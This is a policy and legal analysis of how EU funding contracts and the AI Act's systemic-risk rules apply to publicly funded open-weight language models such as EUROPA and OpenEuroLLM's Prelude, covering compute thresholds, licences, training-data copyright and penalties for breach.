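# Open release duties for publicly funded AI models and the EU rules on systemic risk

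## Background: publicly funded models and the question of release

The European Union pays for the training of large AI models and expects the developers to publish them. It also regulates such models through the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, which places extra duties on the developers of the most capable ones. Both policies may apply to a model from a project called EUROPA.

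On 19 June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, named the EUROPA consortium as the sole winner of its Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The Italian company Domyn leads the consortium, together with Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. According to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the model will be openly available in all 24 official EU languages. The competition called for a model with more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The prize is computing time rather than cash, and the winner gets up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for one year, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). The source of the remaining money is less clear. Marchandon, in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*, reported for Reuters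 that Domyn would not disclose the funding, though it named Abu Dhabi's G42 among its backers.

The competition required full alignment with the AI Act and with "Open Science principles (including open weights and architecture)". *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026), a launch notice from the Italian supercomputing centre CINECA, lists both requirements on a single line, with no priority between them. This matters more than it would for a small model, because the AI Act treats the most advanced models differently from the rest and the Commission wants this one to compete with the best in the world. A Taiwanese news report, *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), put the planned size at about 500 billion parameters and the release in 2027.

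### What a developer hands over when it publishes weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the list through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, also known as parameters. The weights start out random. During training, the program compares each prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, repeating this over billions or trillions of tokens. What the model can do after training depends on the final values of the weights.

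A trained model is stored as a large file of numbers plus a short description of how to arrange them. OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded project, lists 9,094,607,872 weights for its experimental model Prelude. At two bytes each, they take up 18.19 gigabytes, and a few lines of code are enough to download and start the model. A model with 500 billion weights stored the same way would take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Running it is harder, because the weights alone would fill the memory of more than a dozen data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each, but a company, a university or anyone else with the budget to rent such machines could do it.

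Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own hardware, for any purpose, without the developer seeing the questions or the answers. They can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training for a short while on examples they choose, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes in Slovenian. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained refusal of dangerous requests, because that behaviour is stored in the weights. Prelude's developers have applied no safety training so far, so it has no trained refusals to remove, and they recommend it for research only. Anyone with the file can also pass on the original or the altered version, which a free licence such as Apache 2.0, the one covering Prelude, expressly permits.

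A developer cannot take back published weights. The model runs without a password from the developer or a connection to its servers, so the developer cannot switch it off. Nobody keeps a full list of who holds copies. Apache 2.0 grants its copyright permissions irrevocably, and even a revocable licence would do little against a person who means to misuse the model. The European Commission can ask a provider to recall a model from the market, according to its guidelines on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). That could work well for a hosted product, but a recall of published weights could clear only the official download page and perhaps the larger mirror sites, and every private copy would still work.

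Although release is irreversible, a developer that finds a fault can publish a corrected version and warn people against using the old one. Most ordinary users will probably switch, if only because newer models are better. Those who keep the old weights will be the ones who want something the new version won't do. A developer that waits can therefore still publish later, but it cannot withdraw a model once it is out. Waiting also has a drawback, since models become outdated quickly.

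The same permanence is a large part of why European governments want open models. If nobody can recall the weights, no foreign supplier or government can cut off the people who depend on them. Marchandon's report presents the EUROPA project in the context of growing concern over US export controls on Anthropic's models. The two sides of the release debate mostly focus on different consequences of this permanence.

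### Hosted, open and fully open

The alternative to publishing weights is to host the model. The developer keeps the file on its own servers, and users send requests over the internet, usually for a fee. The developer can then filter requests, block an abusive customer, repair a fault for everybody at once or withdraw the model. Users have to send their data to somebody else's machines and trust that the service will still be there next year. Two governments have already treated this difference as decisive. Marchandon noted that Italy and Czechia restrict remote use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek but allow organisations to run the same models on local hardware, because their concern was with the hosting. Somebody worried about what a capable model could help a criminal to do would instead see the local copy as the problem.

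From here on, "open release" means publishing a model's weights under a free licence for anyone to download, use and modify. Domyn (2026) released Domyn Small, a 10-billion-parameter model, this way in May under the permissive MIT licence. Open release lets outsiders run and adapt a model, but it doesn't let them find out what data it was trained on or repeat the training to check the developer's account of it.

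That requires a fully open release, which adds the training data, the code and the records of the training run. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude* is nearly a textbook example. Along with the weights, the project publishes the composition and sources of the training data, the configuration file for the run, live curves of the training metrics and the evaluation scores. It also publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals during training (here every 2,400 steps, out of a planned 1.19 million). Researchers can use these to trace when in training a model gained an ability, which the finished weights alone would not show.

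It is not yet certain which kind of release EUROPA will be. The launch notice requests open weights and architecture, which an open release would satisfy. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, went further and told Reuters that the model would be fully open-source and reproducible. Reproducing it would require the data and the code. But Domyn also plans to gather data from governments and other institutional partners, who may not let it publish everything they supply. The Commission and the press both call the project "open-source", a term that covers either outcome.

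### Who pays and who builds

Public money reaches these projects by several routes. Horizon Europe is the EU's main programme for research and innovation. The separate Digital Europe Programme pays for digital capacity and for helping companies and public bodies adopt technology. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is a legal and funding body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers and allot time on them. It has procured 12 so far, including JUPITER in Germany (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

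The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these developers' obligations, including through fines. The Commission, which selected EUROPA, will therefore also regulate it.

OpenEuroLLM is the older of the two projects discussed most often below. It is a consortium of 20 universities, companies and computing centres, coordinated by Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague and co-led by Peter Sarlin of the Finnish company AMD Silo AI. Work began on 1 February 2025, according to LUMI's *Open LLMs for transparent AI in Europe*. The project aims to build a family of multilingual models whose data, software and evaluations are as open as their weights. An early model, Prelude, has 9 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter model is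 in the first stages of training. In OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), the project reported a substantial allocation of computing time on four EuroHPC machines, but Hajič still described the need for more as a significant challenge.

EUROPA is one company's attempt to build a leading model, unlike OpenEuroLLM, which is a research network that sometimes struggles to get enough computing time. The competition rules required a private company to lead the project, and applicants had to show that they had already developed models of more than 100 billion parameters. Domyn had developed Colosseum-355B and the 263-billion-parameter Domyn-Large, both of which heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* describes as products for closely regulated industries such as finance. EUROPA's model will be trained from scratch, with one of the largest allocations of public AI computing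 that the EU has made.

The Digital Europe Programme funds OpenEuroLLM under grant agreement 101195233, according to the project's own pages and a set of slides by Hajič. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM* lists the EU's contribution as €20.65 million. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM* gives €37.4 million for the whole initiative, so much of the money comes from elsewhere, including the Czech education ministry and other national agencies. OpenEuroLLM is commonly mistaken for a Horizon Europe project, probably partly because Horizon Europe supported EuroLLM, a separate project with nearly the same name, according to CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe*. The two teams have worked together on training data.

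The distinction matters in practice because each programme attaches its own conditions to its funding. A publication duty in a Horizon Europe grant, for example, does not determine what OpenEuroLLM has to publish. EUROPA's case is more complicated. AI-BOOST, a Horizon Europe project, ran the competition, but the winner receives time on EuroHPC's machines and must also follow the competition's own rules.

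### Training compute

The AI Act's first test for identifying the most advanced models is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and so poses systemic risk. A developer may contest the presumption, and the Commission may also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The developer of a model with this status loses the exemptions that the Act otherwise gives to open-source models.

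For a common type of language model there is a rule of thumb, which the European Commission includes in its guidelines:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the program uses each parameter about once per token, in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as many operations, or four more.

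For a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission's annex gives the same figure for a model of that size. The systemic-risk threshold is about 130 times higher. Parameters and tokens count equally, so a developer could reach the threshold with a much bigger model, much more text, or some of both, and the parameter count alone does not show whether a model has reached it.

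The formula assumes a dense model, in which every weight is used to process every token. But the competition encouraged applicants to use a "mixture of experts", which divides much of the model into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. For such a model, the formula should count only the parameters that are active for each token. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion at a time, training it takes roughly a tenth of the compute that a dense model of the same total size would need for the same text. EUROPA may therefore be further from the threshold than "more than 400 billion parameters" suggests.

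One can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts either method as long as the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. The hardware method is useful for a funder that awards machine time, because the size of the award limits the compute it can provide. That limit doesn't cover any further training the developer does on its own machines, which also counts towards the total.

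### Two questions

If EUROPA or a later project crosses the threshold, its developer will have to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. It will also have undertaken to publish the weights, which it can never recall once they are released. These duties might not conflict, since the developer could evaluate the model, find the risks acceptable and publish. The difficulty arises if the evaluation finds unacceptable risks after the public has already paid for an open model.

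The second question is whether funders should provide for that case in their terms beforehand, with a release condition that makes publication depend on the result of an evaluation or on widening access in stages. Answering the first question doesn't settle this one. Even if the AI Act already allows or obliges a developer to hold back a dangerous model, a funder might want to state this in the contract to avoid a dispute once the model is finished. And if the duties do clash, a funder could remove the clash by rewording its publication clause, without setting up any tests. Much depends on the existing contract terms.

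## What the funding contracts require projects to publish

An EU-funded project's publication duties come from several documents. Each funding programme has a standard contract, the model grant agreement, which successful applicants sign largely unchanged. The funder adds call conditions, which are the requirements for one competition. The consortium's work plan is annexed to the contract, so if a team promised a downloadable model in its application, that promise becomes part of the contract. Horizon Europe's standard contract does not itself require projects to publish their models.

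### What Horizon Europe requires of every project

The current Horizon Europe grant template is the European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026), dated 1 June. It governs any model that researchers train under an ordinary Horizon Europe grant. OpenEuroLLM has a separate Digital Europe contract, with articles that cover the same subjects under the same numbers. It is unclear how far the Horizon Europe template applies to EUROPA.

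Article 17, on communication and dissemination, is mostly about publicity, including how a project should display the European flag. The open-science rules are in Annex 5, and they are strictest for papers. A team has to place every peer-reviewed article in a trusted repository, free for anyone to read, by the day of publication. The article must normally carry a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with attribution. The repository entry must also include information about anything else a reader would need to check the conclusions.

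Research data come under a looser rule, "as open as possible as closed as necessary". The team must write a data management plan, deposit the data it generates and open them under a similar licence. It can keep some or all of the data closed if openness would harm its legitimate interests, including commercial ones, or conflict with other constraints such as the EU's competitive interests. It must justify this in the plan, but the clause doesn't mention any need for the funder's consent.

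The clauses that make open access mandatory cover only publications and data. The annex's definition of "research outputs" also includes other engineered results such as software, algorithms and models, but the definition does not require grant holders to publish them.

If a university trains a language model under a grant whose call conditions don't mention weights, the funder's best argument for requiring their release is the general dissemination clause. This clause requires teams to disseminate their results "as soon as feasible, in a publicly available format", and a trained model is plainly a result. However, the annex defines dissemination as public disclosure by appropriate means, including scientific publications, so a detailed paper would probably be enough. The duty is also subject to intellectual property protection, "security rules or legitimate interests", which a university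 could cite if it wanted to license the model to a company.

The definition lists data and models separately, so the funder could not convincingly argue instead that weights are data because the file contains only numbers. Even if weights did count as data, the exceptions for legitimate interests would still apply.

The rules for public emergencies further weaken the funder's case. If the call conditions provide for it, the funder can, until four years after the project ends, require a team in an emergency to deposit "any research output" immediately and give open access to it. That phrase covers models, but the drafters didn't use it for the everyday duty. The template does not by itself compel anyone to release weights.

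Under the funding contract, the team must comply with any further dissemination or open-science obligations in the call conditions, so one sentence in a call is enough to make an optional release compulsory.

Other clauses discourage free publication. Teams must protect their results where protection is possible and justified, and for four years after the project they must use their best efforts to exploit them, commercially or otherwise. They may grant exclusive licences if this doesn't breach their other obligations. Each partner in a consortium also gets 15 days' notice of a planned disclosure. A partner that shows the disclosure would significantly harm its legitimate interests can delay it until the others take steps to protect those interests.

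The security provisions are stronger. If the funder attaches a security recommendation that restricts disclosure, the team needs written approval before it discloses the information concerned. Some calls also limit participation for strategic or security reasons, and teams funded under them need prior approval to license their results to third parties in countries outside the call's list. An open licence also covers people in those countries, so these teams couldn't release their weights under one without that approval. This limit depends on who receives the results, not on what the model can do. A security recommendation could in principle cover a model with dangerous abilities, but only if someone at the funder anticipated the danger.

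The June 2026 revision concerned dual use and left these requirements unchanged. Projects must still focus exclusively on civil applications by default, but a call can now provide otherwise.

### The call behind OpenEuroLLM

The Digital Europe call is far more explicit about models. In the European Commission's *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024), a topic called FINETUNE offered €25 million for one high-performing open-source European model that others, especially small companies, could adapt. The EU would cover half the costs, or three-quarters for small and medium-sized companies. The winner had to release the model under an open licence together with "all relevant components", which the call lists as properly anonymised training datasets, algorithms and weights. The Commission contrasted this with existing open-source models, most of which come without their data.

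The next sentence of the call is harder to reconcile with an open licence. "To consider security concerns", a European entity outside foreign control would license the model and its components to "European actors meeting the necessary conditions". The Commission had not yet chosen the entity, but suggested the AI-on-Demand platform (an EU-backed portal for AI tools), a future consortium of member states, or a body that the applicants might propose.

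An open licence lets anyone who receives a model pass it on, so a Slovak company with a copy could post it for the whole world. To keep the model among European actors, the licence would have to forbid redistribution, and then it would no longer be open. Perhaps the drafters only wanted a European body to look after European users, without excluding anyone else, but the reference to security concerns fits poorly with that reading.

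OpenEuroLLM released Prelude in early December 2026. The table compares the call with the contents of the release, as described in OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*.

| Wording of the February 2024 call | Prelude 9B |
|---|---|
| Open licence | Apache 2.0 |
| Model weights | Base model, plus checkpoints from during training |
| Algorithms | Training code, configuration and logs |
| Anonymised training datasets | Data for the main training phase; data for the final phase still to come |
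| Scaling up an existing European model | New model that closely follows the architecture of Qwen 3, from China's Alibaba |
| All official EU languages | 35 languages; English, mathematics and code make up 80% of the data |
| Validation of the safety of the deployable model | No safety training or filtering; a further-trained version due within weeks |
| Licensing to European actors by a European entity | Public download for anyone |

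The missing data are from the annealing phase, the last stretch of training, when developers make smaller adjustments to the model and usually switch to better text. OpenEuroLLM is still preparing them for release. Otherwise, the project published more than the call required, including training logs and intermediate checkpoints, which the call did not mention. The gap in the safety row is probably less serious than it looks, because the call refers to a "deployable" model and the developers warn against deploying Prelude as a chatbot in its present form.

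As for the last row, the announcement links directly to a download page on Hugging Face, an American company's model-sharing site, and doesn't mention European actors or a licensing body.

One possible explanation is that the clause no longer exists. The wording above dates from February 2024, and the Commission amended the call that May, before applications closed. The clause could have changed then or when the Commission and the consortium later drew up the grant. The Commission could also have approved the wider release.

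The formal restriction may be narrower than the topic's language suggests. It comes from Article 12(6) of the Digital Europe regulation, which lets the Commission limit participation for security reasons. For AI topics, a company under non-EU control can still take part if it guarantees that its involvement won't harm European security. AMD Silo AI, which co-leads OpenEuroLLM and has an American parent, would ordinarily need to give this guarantee. According to an annex to the European Commission's call, these restrictions also bring in special rules on transfers and "exclusive licensing" of results. Prelude's Apache 2.0 licence is non-exclusive, so it would raise no problem under that wording. But the call's legal section refers to "limitations to transfers and licensing", without the word "exclusive", and the similarly titled clause in the Horizon Europe template covers every kind of licence,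 so the call alone doesn't settle whether the rules apply to non-exclusive licences.

An unnoticed breach seems the least likely explanation, because the consortium has advertised full openness for nearly two years while taking EU money, and the Commission can hardly have missed that. If the clause still applies, it would matter more for a later, more capable model than for a 9-billion-parameter research base.

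The call is also unusual because it already contains a kind of safety requirement. Applicants had to pay attention to security "through appropriate testing procedures, in compliance with the future AI Act", and the Commission listed validation of the model's safety among its indicators of success. But it did not make release conditional on the result, or say who would decide whether the model had passed. The Commission did make one stage of a grant depend on another elsewhere in the same document, for a project on magnetic resonance imaging, where the second phase, with trials in patients, should start only if the first had succeeded.

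The call's legal section marks "additional dissemination obligations", one of its standard options, as "No". The obligation to release the weights therefore comes from the topic description and from whatever the consortium wrote in its work plan to match it.

### Copyright and the training data

A developer can usually decide on its own to publish the weights of a model it has trained. To publish the training data, it also needs rights that it often doesn't have, because a large language model learns from trillions of words written by other people, many of whom still hold the copyright.

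Since 2019, EU copyright law has let anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, which means analysing them by computer, unless the rightholder has opted out. Research organisations have a wider exception with no opt-out. The AI Act treats model training as a use of these exceptions, although some rightholders dispute that the exceptions cover it. The exceptions allow copying for analysis but not sharing the copies with the public. A project might therefore train lawfully on a newspaper's archive but break the law by including that archive in its data release.

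A free licence on the dataset doesn't solve this. OpenEuroLLM can license its own selection, cleaning and packaging of the text, but it can't license web pages that it didn't write. Much of Prelude's data comes from collections that other groups had already put online, such as DCLM (filtered web text) and FinePDFs (text from PDF files). That makes a data release much more practical, since anybody could fetch the same text from the original source, but it doesn't change the rights in the underlying pages.

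The Horizon Europe and Digital Europe terms differ in how they deal with copyright in training data. Horizon Europe's data duty applies to digital research data "generated in the action", a phrase that fits test results or new annotations better than text collected from the web. Its exceptions for other constraints would probably cover third-party copyright in any case. The Digital Europe topic requires projects to release the training datasets, with anonymisation as the only qualification. Anonymisation protects people whose personal details appear in the text, but it doesn't affect copyright. Read literally, the call could therefore require the consortium to release text it has no right to share, though a sensible funder would presumably accept as much as the law allows.

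One partial solution is to publish a catalogue of the training data and the code that collects and packs the text, as OpenEuroLLM does. An outsider can then study the mixture and rebuild much of it, though the rebuilt version becomes less exact over time as sites close and pages change. A stricter solution is to train only on text that is out of copyright or under a free licence, and then publish all of it. This leaves the developer with less text, which would probably be most harmful for the smaller European languages, where little text is available to begin with.

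The data that Domyn plans to gather from governments creates another difficulty for EUROPA. Uljan Sharka, Domyn's chief executive, told Marchandon in June that he expected the first agreements within weeks. If a ministry insisted on keeping its records private, outsiders couldn't repeat the training even if they had the weights. The competition's published terms don't mention contracts with data suppliers.

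Copyright is a reason to withhold data, but much less of a reason to withhold weights. A funder could therefore be lenient about data and still require the developer to release the weights.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The public terms of the competition that EUROPA won are much less detailed than the two grant texts. CINECA's launch notice is the most specific of them, with its single line on the AI Act and open weights. The European Commission wrote that it expected open models, widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses "across Europe". *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, a notice from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body for small technology companies, lists a commitment to open science, AI Act compliance and "broad community access to resulting models" among the eligibility criteria.

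The notices don't specify a licence. "Open weights" could mean Apache 2.0 or a licence that prohibits certain uses or excludes large commercial users, and the choice affects whether the model counts as open source under the AI Act. The notices don't set a publication date either. Sharka's promise to release within a year is the company's own, and a contractual deadline would give a developer less freedom to extend its tests. It is also unclear whether Domyn must publish intermediate versions or only the final one. CINECA told applicants to read a separate Guide for Applicants, so the notices are only a summary, and the exact duties will depend on that guide and the agreement with the winner.

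Committing to openness in order to enter a competition is also different from being obliged to release the weights at the end of it. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance lists the commitment as an eligibility condition, which a winner would still have met even if it later changed its mind. To enforce the commitment, the funder would need a matching clause in the final agreement. The agreement very probably has one, given how prominently the Commission has advertised the open model.

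If the AI Act forbade a particular release, the duty to publish would have to give way. A contract can't normally oblige someone to break the law, and the Horizon Europe template expressly requires teams to comply with applicable EU law. It is harder to decide what to do when the Act permits a release that the developer or an outside expert considers unwise. The law would not resolve that question, and Domyn would still have a contract that requires open weights.

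The Commission's previous competition did not require winners to release their models. The AI-BOOST project launched the Large AI Grand Challenge in November 2023 and chose four start-ups from 94 proposals. They shared €1 million and eight million processor-hours on the supercomputers LUMI and Leonardo, and a fifth company later received money and time on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. Each winner had 12 months to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters. The companies could then either release their models under an open-source licence that excluded commercial use or publish what they had learned, according to *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, an article from CORDIS, the Commission's research news service.

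A company could therefore have written a paper instead of publishing its model. This option was probably meant to protect the start-ups' business, as was the restriction to non-commercial use, which most definitions of open source would not allow. But a team that discovered something alarming in its tests could also have used it. For the 2026 competition, the Commission raised the minimum size of the model more than thirteenfold and, as far as the notices show, removed the option of not publishing it.

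### Public models elsewhere

Switzerland has taken a slightly more cautious route with Apertus, a fully open model that several public institutions built together. Its licence is Apache 2.0, but users have to register and accept a usage policy before they download it from the official page. Under the policy, they are also supposed to apply an updated filter every six months to handle requests from people who want their personal data deleted. Registration gives the developers a record of who downloaded the model from them and a way to contact those users. People could avoid registering, because the licence allows registered users to post copies elsewhere. But Apertus shows that a publicly funded project can add a step before the download and still call its model fully open.

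The US National Science Foundation is helping to pay for open models from Ai2, a research institute in Seattle. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, says Ai2's Olmo models have so far all been fully open and released under Apache 2.0. This doesn't show what the federal grant requires, because Ai2 already published its models this way before it received the award. Similarly, OpenEuroLLM's members include universities and research groups that might well have published everything even if the call hadn't required it, so the contract may not account for all of the project's openness.

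The EU's next large investment will be in AI gigafactories, computing centres built for training very large models. A 2026 Council regulation added them to EuroHPC JU's mandate. The joint undertaking's announcement sets no publication duty for their users. If companies paid a commercial price for computing time, the case for such a duty would be weaker than for EUROPA. Subsidised time would raise the same question as the Grand Challenge, quite possibly with more computing power involved.

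### Penalties for a breach

If a Horizon Europe team fails to meet its publication duties, the funder may reduce its grant. The funder may also suspend payments or terminate the grant for a serious breach, which can include failing to comply with the call conditions. Under the European Commission's template, any reduction must be proportionate to the seriousness and duration of the breach, and the funder calculates it separately for each member of the consortium. The funder must notify the team and allow 30 days for a reply. Disputes with EU participants go to the EU's General Court.

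By the time a model is ready for release, the team has usually received much of the money. In the Digital Europe call, the first payment is normally 80% of the maximum grant, which would be about €16.5 million of OpenEuroLLM's €20.65 million EU contribution. If the funder reduces the grant below what it has already paid, it can recover the difference, even after the project has ended. In practice, it would be demanding money back from universities that had spent it on salaries, because they had been too cautious about releasing a model. The Commission seems unlikely to press for the full amount.

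These penalties affect money and participation. If a team fails to publish, the funder can cut its grant, and the team can still publish later. The funder can cut the grant by the same amount if a team publishes weights that a security clause required it to withhold, but the weights stay public.

A team worried that its model is dangerous could ask to amend the contract so that it can withhold the model. The template also requires the team to inform the funder immediately of circumstances that affect its ability to comply. The funder has 45 days to answer an amendment request, or longer if the assessment requires it. If the funder doesn't answer, the request counts as rejected, and the team would still have to release the model.

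Even a sympathetic funder might hesitate to let a project drop its openness commitment, because openness was one of the competition's requirements and the losing applicants could fairly object. Under the template, the funder may terminate a grant if the changes needed to continue it would call the original award into question or treat applicants unequally. A delay of a few months for further tests would be much easier to justify than a permanent refusal to publish.

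Teams must inform the funder before any communication or dissemination activity that they expect to have a major media impact. The funder would therefore hear about a major launch in advance, but this duty doesn't give it a veto.

Such penalties fit EUROPA poorly because its prize is a year of computing time, and Domyn will have used most of it before the model is finished. The Commission can't take that time back, but it could refuse further allocations or, if the agreement allows, claim the value of the time used. It would have more power over Domyn as a regulator, because the AI Act lets it fine the developer of a general-purpose model regardless of the funding contract's terms.

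## What the AI Act requires of an open model with systemic risk

The AI Act lets developers publish the weights of a model with systemic risk without a permit from the Commission. However, it withdraws the exemptions that open models normally have and gives the developer four further duties, which are the same for open and closed models. Some of these duties are hard to carry out once the weights are public.

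### The exemptions and the added duties

The Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the person or organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider of a consortium's model is usually the coordinator. A developer that uploads its model to somebody else's site, such as Hugging Face, is still the provider. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

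The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, which is one hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. A 9-billion-parameter model such as Prelude would reach 10^23 FLOP after training on about 1.8 trillion tokens.

Article 53 gives providers of such models four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and provide it to the AI Office on request. They must give information to companies that want to build the model into their products. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs from text and data mining, and they must publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

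Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of open models from the duties to write technical documentation, give information to other companies and appoint a representative. Lawmakers reasoned that a model is already fairly transparent if its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. They still required every provider to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because weights reveal little about the text used to train a model. This reasoning appears in the European Commission's *Recital 104*, which reproduces one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. Under the same recital, an open licence is not enough to exempt a model with systemic risk.

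Article 55 contains the four added duties. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) summarises them for the Linux Foundation's European branch. The table assumes that the Commission has not individually designated the smaller model as having systemic risk.

| Duty | Open model below the threshold | Open model with systemic risk | Closed model with systemic risk |
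|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Exempt | Required | Required |
| Information for companies building on the model | Exempt | Required | Required |
| Representative in the EU, for providers outside it | Exempt | Required | Required |
| Copyright policy | Required | Required | Required |
| Public summary of training content | Required | Required | Required |
| Notifying the Commission | No duty | Required | Required |
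| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No duty | Required | Required |
| Assessing and mitigating systemic risks | No duty | Required | Required |
| Tracking and reporting serious incidents | No duty | Required | Required |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | No duty | Required | Required |

A developer based in the EU loses only the two exemptions on documentation, because the rule on representatives never applied to it. A project like OpenEuroLLM, which publishes its training code, logs and evaluation scores, already has much of the material for that documentation. Most of the extra work comes from Article 55, which the open-source exemptions never covered.

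### How a model gets systemic-risk status

A model normally gets systemic-risk status by crossing the compute threshold. Under *Article 51* of the Act, the European Commission can also designate a smaller model with capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission notes in a set of published answers that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive for designation. Another criterion is reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Since people can download an open model without registering, its reach would be harder to establish.

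The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing time in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. A team that wins a large allocation on a supercomputer might therefore have to notify the Commission before it has a model to test. *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the same reason for early notice and adds that such notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because compliance measures may be harder to implement after release. Lawmakers evidently knew that released weights cannot be recalled, and they required early notice instead of banning release.

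The provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show, for example with actual or forecast benchmark scores, that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones despite the compute used to train it. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a level that rises as the best models improve, so the provider of a model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP should find it easier over time to rebut the presumption. The Commission will also take into account how far a model exceeds that threshold.

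A developer can't rebut the presumption of systemic risk by pointing to safety measures, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. In the Commission's view, the model still poses the risk and these measures are part of managing it. The duties apply from when the model meets the criterion, and submitting arguments doesn't suspend them. A developer that publishes the model before the Commission decides could therefore already be in breach if the Commission rejects its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the model loses its systemic-risk status and can benefit from the open-source exemptions again.

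The Commission could also designate a model after its release, perhaps because users had found unexpected abilities in it. The added duties would begin on the day the provider learned of the decision, when others would already have copies of the weights. The provider could ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and would have to give new reasons.

### Which licences qualify

To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Apache 2.0 and MIT should qualify, since they require little more than credit and a copy of the licence. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or redistribution, or if it makes companies with very many users apply for a separate licence. The licence in the Commission's own 2023 Large AI Grand Challenge would not have qualified, because it banned commercial use.

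Many models on public sites may not meet the first condition because they have no licence. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) cites earlier research which found that only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declare a licence in machine-readable form. Some of the others may have a licence in a text file, but a model with no licence gives users none of the necessary permissions.

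The developer must not charge for the model. The Commission interprets charging broadly, to include compulsory support contracts and advertising on a site that is the only place to use the model. Optional paid services are acceptable, so a company like Domyn could sell support or a premium version alongside the free weights.

The test allows some precautions. A developer can verify users before they download the model, provided it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It can also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria. The Open Source Initiative, a standards body, allows no restrictions on fields of use in its long-standing definition of open-source software. The Commission's guidelines are not entirely consistent about restrictions on use. One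 paragraph permits none beyond requiring credit and matching licence terms, but the exception for safety appears four paragraphs later.

The Commission wrote the Digital Europe call behind OpenEuroLLM, and the call's text suggested limiting the model's licence to "European actors". If the project had done so, the Commission would probably have refused to treat the model as open source under the AI Act, because of the rule against discrimination by country.

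It is less clear whether a model can keep the exemptions if it requires registration, as Switzerland's Apertus does. The Commission treats a demand for personal data as payment unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security. Apertus's developers want to be able to contact users about a filter for personal data, which is a protective purpose but may not count as security. If they lost the exemptions, they would also need a representative in the EU because they are based outside it.

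### What restricted access costs

A funded team might plan to give a model to selected partners, then offer it as a hosted service, and publish the weights some months later. If the model is below the threshold, the team cannot claim the open-source exemptions during the first two stages, because the weights are not yet public. It would have to write the technical documentation and the information for other companies. This would add little work for a fully open project in the EU, which would probably prepare most of the material anyway. The team could avoid even that extra work by using a simple identity check before download.

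A model with systemic risk does not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions, so its developer has the same duties under the Act whether it publishes the weights immediately, later or never. The Act therefore gives a developer no legal reason to hurry the release of its most capable model. A delay could still breach the funding contract, which has its own definition of openness and perhaps a deadline.

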